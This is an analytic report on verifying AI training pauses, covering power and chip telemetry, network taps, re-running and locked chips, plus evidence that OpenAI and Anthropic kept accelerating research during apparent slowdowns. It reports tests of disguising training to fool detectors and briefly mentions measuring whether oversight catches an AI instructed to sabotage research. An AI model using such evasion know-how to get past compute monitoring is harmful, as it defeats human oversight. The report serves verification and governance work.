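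Three groups published tests of this idea in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They trained a classifier on data from 1,404 runs, which used nine chip models in groups of up to eight chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. The weight-update step was the easiest part of training to recognise.

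Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in the power use of a whole facility. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links get congested, so they used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. An ordinary meter would work if it took at least two readings a second. They had no measurements from a real facility and tested the method on simulated data.

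All three groups also tried to disguise training as something else.

| Test | Source of the reading | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98.2% of all samples classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 97% of all samples classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
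| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

The disguises also required a lot of extra computing power. The one in the last row, for example, nearly doubled the amount needed to train a small model to the same standard.

Even small error rates can produce many false alarms in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.1 per cent of other work as training, so in a data centre with 100,000 chips, all serving customers, it would flag about 3,100 of them at any one time. Repeated readings would clear many of these, unless certain kinds of job cause most of the errors. Kimpson and colleagues allowed a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods, or about three a day. Combining a whole day's readings reduced this to about one false alarm in a thousand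 days.

A facility meter also detects training only by its rhythm, and bulk testing of a finished model may produce a similar one. If the meter picks up a training run, it can't show which run it is or how large.

### Measuring the total amount of computing

Someone who wanted to confirm a slowdown might hope to read the total amount of computing from the electricity bill. The same three researchers examined this in a companion paper. The energy that a machine uses is

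energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The inspector sees only the total energy used, which doesn't give an exact count of operations because the energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. For example, if each operation used between 1 and 2 units of energy (the numbers are invented), a total of 100 units could mean anywhere from 50 to 100 operations.

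Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because the chip handles some formats faster than others. The worst case may not be achievable, but they found a way to hide at least 41 per cent. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspector could also re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions. Power readings alone are therefore much better evidence that no large pretraining run is under way than that a developer is computing less.

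### Recording what enters and leaves

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, to record hashes of the traffic between machines. An inspector later picks some records at random, and computers with no outside connection repeat the declared work and compare the results. The developer's data stays in the room with these computers, and only the verdict leaves. The paper keeps zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the underlying data, as a fallback until they mature.

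*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related scheme in which the inspector picks one of the cluster's outputs and asks the developer to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less information from undeclared work the output could contain.

Taps combined with re-running could show whether the developer is using a new model, which a power meter can't do. If taps covered the clusters that Anthropic's researchers use, outsiders could check whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait.

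*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that aggregate figures, such as a model's training compute or the share of compute used for training, are not enough to tell whether a party is keeping an agreement. This is certainly true of short pauses, since OpenAI could have halted one RL run and given its chips to another without changing either figure.

### Chips with built-in reporting or locks

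A chip that could produce a trustworthy record of its own use would make much of this equipment unnecessary. Rahman and Tajdari write that an inspector could rely on their method only if the chip's owner could not alter the readings inside the chip, substitute other readings on the way to the inspector, or replace the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November that monitoring firmware of this kind did not yet exist.

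Other researchers have proposed chips that work only with a current licence. An expired licence would be the most direct proof of a halt on those chips, but it would also stop the developer from using them to serve customers or test safeguards.

The table compares these methods.

| Method | What it could confirm | Who must cooperate | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and inspection | Where a large run could happen | Developer, cloud companies and chip makers | Needs no new technology |
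| Signed logs with re-running | That a declared run went as described | Developer, which must keep full records | Exact re-running shown only for small models |
| Power readings | No large pretraining run at a site | Whoever owns the site | Tests on single chips and simulations |
| Network taps with re-running | Only approved models in use | Developer and cloud companies, on every cluster | Designs and an early pilot |
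| Chips with reporting or locks | No forbidden work on those chips | Chip makers as well as developers | Secure versions not yet built |

### Why RL resembles serving

All three classification tests compared ordinary serving with training in which the chips spend much of their time updating weights. In RL, a model attempting its tasks runs much as it would for a customer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from RL experiments, reports that RL spends most of its time generating these attempts rather than updating weights.

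A reinforcement learning (RL) run may generate attempts and update the model's weights on different machines. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run in which a small group of servers updated the weights, a larger group generated attempts, and a separate cluster graded them. Someone who measured a server in the larger group would have seen a model producing text. The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* adds that RL needs little communication between servers, so the heavy network traffic typical of pretraining may be missing too.

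RL training still differs from serving customers in some ways. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a company usually serves the same model for a long time, whereas in RL the model keeps changing. RL software also draws its tasks repeatedly from a fixed collection and tries to finish a whole batch quickly, while a service has to answer each customer promptly. An inspector who could confirm that a cluster's weights had stayed the same for two weeks would have good evidence that no ordinary RL run was using it, but a power meter can't show whether the weights have changed.

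Safety evaluations are even harder to distinguish from RL, because in both a model attempts tasks and software grades the results. The difference is whether anyone later uses the grades to adjust the weights.

Small experiments are easy to miss among other activity. Kimpson and colleagues included eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background of every simulation, whether or not a large run was present, and set their alarm to ignore these jobs.

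OpenAI's pause in August was hard to check from outside. The RL it stopped was the kind that is hardest to recognise with outside instruments, and the small-scale training and evaluations that continued look a lot like it.

### Checking a two-week stop

Suppose OpenAI agreed in advance to let an inspector confirm that one RL run was paused from 1 to 15 August (invented dates). On the first day, the company would hand over a hash of the run's latest weights, a list of the chips the run had been using and a list of the jobs that would replace it. For two weeks, the inspector would use network taps and re-run declared jobs to check that those chips did only the declared work.

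On 15 August the inspector would repeat the first few training steps taken after the restart, starting from the 1 August weights. A match would show that the run had resumed where it stopped, but someone could still have trained a copy in the meantime, so the inspector would also have to sample records from OpenAI's other large clusters. By the earlier formula, 29 checks would probably be enough if the copy used a tenth of the chips.

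A power meter would have added very little, because other training continued and the meter could have correctly detected training every day of the pause.

None of this equipment was in place in August, and nobody can record that traffic now. An auditor could still compare OpenAI's job records with its cloud suppliers' and interview the engineers, which would give reasonably good evidence about a single run with known dates.

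To confirm that research as a whole had slowed, the inspector would need several months of records from before and after the supposed change. The records would have to cover every cluster and list pretraining, RL, experiments and serving separately. The inspector would also need to know which models the researchers were using as assistants. Even complete records would show only how much research OpenAI was doing. To measure how fast its models were improving, someone would have to test successive internal models, as METR did at Anthropic. The result would be a range, rather than the yes or no that is possible when checking whether a single run has halted.

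These instruments are better suited to checking Anthropic's delay of pretraining until January, since a large pretraining run should have a strong rhythm. But other training at the same site could produce one too, so the METR employees in Anthropic's offices are still in a better position to check the delay than anyone relying on a meter.

### What has begun since July 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios, and the employees' letter in July asked the US government to help develop the tools. Most of the practical work since then has come from small organisations. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps and re-runs computations on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo lists claims that a developer might want to prove, such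 as that certain chips are only serving models, and asks companies and governments which ones matter most.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site at a government-funded research institute, on a cluster that also does ordinary work. The institute decides how to attack the equipment, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. Lucid has agreed to publish the results, including failures. This is sensible because people who build a detector tend to be poor judges of how easily it fails. Neither company names a leading AI developer as a host for its tests.

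*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the University of Oxford, describes a way to record a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust. It estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, so money can hardly be the main obstacle to a first test.

Governments have mostly held talks. In August, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A week later, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had agreed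 on a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. At the end of November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An incident alert would not show either government whether the other country's developers had stopped a training run.

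Four days before that report, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argued that verification could let the US and China cooperate on a wider range of risks. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the two countries needn't wait for new devices and could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This seems right for a pause at one American company, since METR already has much of the access it would need at Anthropic. It is harder to imagine either government letting the other's auditors read its leading companies' training records, and the taps and sealed rooms are meant for that case.

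## How research can speed up behind outward signs of a slowdown

An inspector who confirmed that OpenAI had stopped an RL run in August would still not know what the company did with the run's chips. OpenAI has since published part of that information, and it is the best public evidence so far that a company can really stop a run and keep doing nearly as much computing.

### Where OpenAI's chips went

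On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to its more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that in the week after the restriction, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the loss.

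These figures also reveal how large Astra's share was. If *A* is Astra's allocation before the restriction and *O* is everyone else's, then

0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *O* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra's share of this computing therefore fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI explained that researchers had found other uses for the chips they could no longer use on Astra.

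The summer still disrupted OpenAI's research. On 20 July the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, and RL computing dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their work under tighter rules. Most of the Astra-class RL between then and 6 August tested safety and security improvements. The 2 per cent figure therefore compares two weeks in which RL was depressed, and OpenAI probably lost a good deal of ordinary RL before then. The chips that moved to weaker models may also have produced less useful results.

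Still, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Someone who knew only about the pause would probably not have expected this. The record may partly reflect the counting method, which includes only "active" experimenters. A researcher whose experiments stopped altogether would no longer be counted, and the average could rise as a result. OpenAI also had far more chips than in 2025.

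### Better assistants that only the staff can use

A company can speed up its research with a model the public has never seen, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos in the spring. Withholding a model also leaves more chips for research.

It is hard to tell how far ahead these hidden models are. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) looks at two unreleased Anthropic models that share dates with public ones on METR's chart, and guesses that each came from the same pretraining run as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If that guess is right, some unreleased models are closely related to products already on sale. Others, like Mythos in March, are months ahead.

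The new security rules partly closed this route at OpenAI in August by also limiting what staff could do with Astra. A pause that restricts internal use of the best model is therefore more likely to slow research than one that only stops a training run.

### Agents instead of new staff

Before June, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for less than one eight-hour workday for every workday of human labour. By mid-August the figure was 3.1. By October it was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Outsiders could not have seen this growth from job advertisements or staff counts.

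The cost appears as spending on computing rather than wages. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

Agents can speed up research in a way that hiring can't. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would get much less done, because they would have to coordinate and some work can only happen in sequence. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched its recent acceleration by hiring any number of people.

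But an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported tentatively that frontier agents still struggled with such research. Agents have probably become better at it since then. OpenAI researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later.

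Some of the labour has also gone into safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who changed teams and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

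### A case in which the largest run stops and progress rises

Cotra's formula for the rate of discovery gave experiment computing and labour equal weight. A more general version shows how these changes combine:

rate of discovery ∝ *E*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

*E* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is research labour, including whatever AI adds to it. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. "Discovery" here means finding better ways to train models.

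In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 20 for its largest run, 40 for experiments and 40 to serve customers. It then stops the run. If the 20 units go to experiments, *E* rises from 40 to 60, a factor of 1.5. In the table, *a* is one half and the rate before the pause is set to 1.

| What the developer does after stopping the run | Experiment computing | Labour | Rate of discovery |
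|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chips idle | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Gives the chips to experiments | 1.5 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Also gives staff a better unreleased model | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.34 |
| Gives the chips to experiments and moves a third of its labour to safety | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the company has stopped its largest run, released nothing and hired nobody, yet it is making discoveries about a third faster than before. In the last row, it has made two visible sacrifices but is still making discoveries at exactly the same rate as before.

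People disagree a great deal about how much labour matters. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an increase in productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. With the amount of computing fixed, these estimates correspond to labour exponents of about 0.19 and 0.43:

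log(2) ÷ log(40) ≈ 0.19 and log(2) ÷ log(5) ≈ 0.43

With those exponents, the rate in the third row would be 1.44 or 1.36. The disagreement makes little difference here because most of the gain comes from the chips.

### What if large runs are the bottleneck?

Discoveries don't improve anything until a developer trains a large model with them, an important limit that the formula leaves out.

Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, with a threefold gain in both computing power and efficiency, gives a way to test it. Suppose the scale of training stops growing for a year while efficiency improves at 1.34 times its usual rate. The effective scale of training then grows by

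3^1.34 ≈ 4.4

instead of 9, which is about two-thirds of the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. Discovery has sped up by a third, yet the models are improving a third more slowly. Doubling the usual gains in efficiency to make up the difference would take about 2.7 times the labour, even with 1.5 times the experiment computing.

A halt of a few weeks is different, because chips that arrive during it can be used when training restarts. If the developer in the example delays a run by six weeks, the run finishes six weeks late, but it can use extra discoveries that would have taken about eight weeks at the old rate, so the resulting model would be somewhat better.

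A stricter version of the objection is that small experiments can't show which ideas will work in a large model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Anyone who relied on the small test would have underestimated the improvement by a factor of four. If every important idea needed a full-sized test, stopping the largest run would stop progress, and further experiments would only add to the number of untested ideas.

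Chan and colleagues also mention Whitfill and Wu's argument that computing power and labour are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Sceptics use this to argue that AI agents won't speed up research much, because they will run out of chips to test their ideas on. But if a shortage of computing power for experiments is what holds the agents back, a company relieves it by stopping its largest training run, which frees a lot of chips.

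The evidence on the objection is mixed. OpenAI used a smaller final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's public index roughly coincided with a greater focus on RL. This timing suggests that a new method caused much of the acceleration.

Mythos is evidence to the contrary if its jump came mainly from its size. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that later models might then return to a slower pace, though perhaps still faster than before Mythos. dprkay found that METR's chart fits a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, the large run explains the jump, but something else explains the faster growth afterwards.

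A developer that stopped large runs for a year would therefore probably slow down, however it used its chips. The strict version of the objection looks wrong for a stop of two to six weeks, which could cause only a small delay.

### How much of the research AI already does

Both companies now publish measures of how much of their research AI does. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

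Some of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If those rates had stayed constant while watching training runs grew from none of the delegated tasks to 39 per cent, with writing serving code making up the rest, the overall success rate would have risen from 25 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. A shift that extreme is unlikely, but OpenAI itself warned that the figures do not isolate changes in ability.

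Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI.

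On that scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervise. In August it collaborated with people or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone. Claude rated its own contribution, so the ratings need an outside check, but a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is probably too large to be only an error of judgement.

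Neither measure gives the pace of progress. If Claude removed all the human effort from the 26 per cent of work that it led and was no help with anything else, each researcher could get through

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much. The true figure is probably higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but the percentage alone can't show by how much.

### Why code and staff estimates run high

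Code is easy to count, and AI writes a lot of it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code and everything else a researcher does matter equally, the same kind of formula gives a √8, or 2.8-fold, increase in useful research. But AI-written code is often longer than necessary, and people ask for charts, tests and small tools that they would never have written by hand. If we guess that the new code is twice as long for the same function and that half of it is barely worth having, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to twofold, and the increase in useful research shrinks to √2, or about 1.4-fold.

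A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog made much the same point, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. OpenAI also concedes that the amount of code is hard to interpret because nobody knows how it relates to progress.

Staff estimates have a similar weakness. A person who finishes a task in an hour instead of a day has saved a day only if the task was worth a day's work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that AI changes what work a company does, so the share of work done by AI can be misleading. Chan and colleagues add that people may exaggerate the benefit of a new tool, or underrate it once they are used to it.

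Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which would mean cutting the time the same work takes by about 92 per cent. A survey question that forces a trade-off gives a much lower figure. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If the remaining 60 per cent with agents could do as much as the whole team without them, agents would multiply each person's work by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

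The two surveys covered different companies and asked different questions. OpenAI's researchers may also have been reluctant to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically, which would make 1.7 too low. But the gap is too wide for an outsider to use either number in the formula with confidence.

### Fourteen measures and who could see them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. A member of OpenAI's team warned in *Research acceleration*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's September figures, that by default only a few AI laboratories will see AI improving itself.

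Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to close this gap. Some come from experiments, such as how well AI does research tasks compared with people, or how often a company's oversight catches an AI instructed to sabotage its work. Others come from staff surveys, the company's accounts, and records of how researchers spend their time and how often AI-written work is defective.

Outsiders could estimate only a few of these measures. They can test released models on research tasks and for misaligned behaviour, and they can use public data to estimate how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given score. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups start with the number of researchers, which they can partly estimate from LinkedIn, and the division of computing power among activities, which they can roughly estimate from spending figures. Outsiders could also estimate computing's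 share of research spending if companies reported it separately from wages. They cannot see time records, defect rates, sabotage attempts or lists of what AI may do without approval unless the company shares them.

How a developer divides its computing power would be the most useful measure for detecting a hidden acceleration. It would reveal a shift from large runs to experiments and internal agents, even if total spending stayed level. It is also among the measures that companies would least like to publish. According to IT之家, Anthropic studied its own allocation for the week of 13 to 20 July, but one week can't show a change, and that week came before the company announced any pause. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry, though these would hide a pause at any one company.

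Companies could also distort the numbers they report. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company about to sell shares might exaggerate it. Even accurate figures could mislead, because a company might automate nearly all its research and still be held up by one step that only people can do. Automating that last step would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress.

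In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, and that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor those figures. But the share of research that Claude leads might well keep rising during a slowdown, since a company can do less research and still automate a larger share of it.

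### What else could produce each sign

The table compares what an outsider would expect to see if a developer had slowed with what three other explanations would produce.

| Sign | Real slowdown | Release hold with internal acceleration | Greater secrecy | Shortage of money or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a pause | Likely | Likely, perhaps only about releases | Unlikely | Possible, as a flattering excuse |
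| Long gap between releases | Yes, after some months | Yes, almost at once | Not by itself | Yes |
| Public scores below trend | Yes, after many months | Yes, until the held models come out | Not if releases continue | Yes, after some months |
| Orders for computing power | Fall, perhaps a year later | Keep rising | No change | Fall if money is short, stay high if chips are late |
| Hiring of researchers | May slow | May slow as agents do more | No change | Slows if money is short |
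| Research papers | Fewer on capabilities, months later | Little change | Far fewer | Little change |
| Staff accounts | Stalled projects, departures to rivals | Faster work, better internal tools | Fewer of any kind | Complaints about chips or budgets |
| Internal scores and computing records | Slower improvement | Faster improvement | Either, with more redactions | Slower improvement and unfilled orders |

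For about the first six months, a real slowdown looks much like a release hold during which research speeds up. Orders for computing power should eventually show the difference, but only if the slowdown lasts. Staff accounts and internal records could show it much sooner, but outsiders can get these only through the company's cooperation or a leak.

The explanations can also overlap, so an outsider who accepts only one can miss part of what is happening. In November, Anthropic was holding back new frontier models from general release, METR had found that the company's progress had roughly doubled, and Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

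### August, calculated twice

Two claims about OpenAI are easy to confuse. One is that the company stopped RL on its latest models for about two weeks in the summer of 2026. The other is that its research slowed, meaning that its best models improved more slowly in the second half of that year than in the first. The table gives invented but plausible likelihood ratios for both.

| Evidence | OpenAI stopped the RL | OpenAI's research slowed |
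|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the pause | 20 | 1.5 |
| No contradiction from the dismissed safety staff | 1.4 | 1 |
| Chips moving from Astra to other models | 1 | 0.5 |
| Astra's release after a normal gap | 1 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's account gets a ratio of 20 for the first claim because a company that had stopped nothing would rarely risk inventing a pause that many of its staff could expose. It gets only 1.5 for the second because a company that stopped this RL and immediately moved every chip to other work would have published almost the same account.

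Suppose an outsider starts at 50 per cent for the first claim, or odds of 1, and 25 per cent for the second, or odds of 1/3. Then

stopped the RL: 1 × 20 × 1.4 = 28, or about 97 per cent

research slowed: 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, or about 17 per cent

The same evidence makes the outsider nearly certain of the pause but slightly less likely than before to believe in a slowdown. Someone who ignored the movement of chips, because it covers only a week, would end at 29 per cent.

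The table has no separate row for the record number of experiments in August because that number comes from the same OpenAI post as the chip figures, and researchers moving freed chips to other work would contribute to both.

Press coverage makes it easy to count the same thing repeatedly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the July shutdown and the two-week pause, but it retells OpenAI's September post. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) drew on that post and on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. Add OpenAI's August post and Altman's remark about pausing training, and a reader might think they had five separate reports of a slowdown. Giving each one a ratio of 1.5 yields

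1/3 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 2.5, or about 72 per cent

Counting OpenAI's account once gives odds of 0.5, or 33 per cent. The other 39 points come from repetition.

To avoid this, the outsider should ask how probable each new report is given the ones already counted. Once OpenAI had published its post, news sites would cover it whether or not the company's research had slowed, so their articles have a ratio close to 1. Altman's remark deserves a slightly higher ratio for the claim that OpenAI stopped the RL, because it came before the company's own account.

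Internal test scores would be much stronger evidence. An evaluator with inside access might report that OpenAI's unreleased models had improved more slowly since August. If such a report were ten times as likely after a real slowdown as without one, it would raise the outsider's probability of a slowdown from 17 to 67 per cent.
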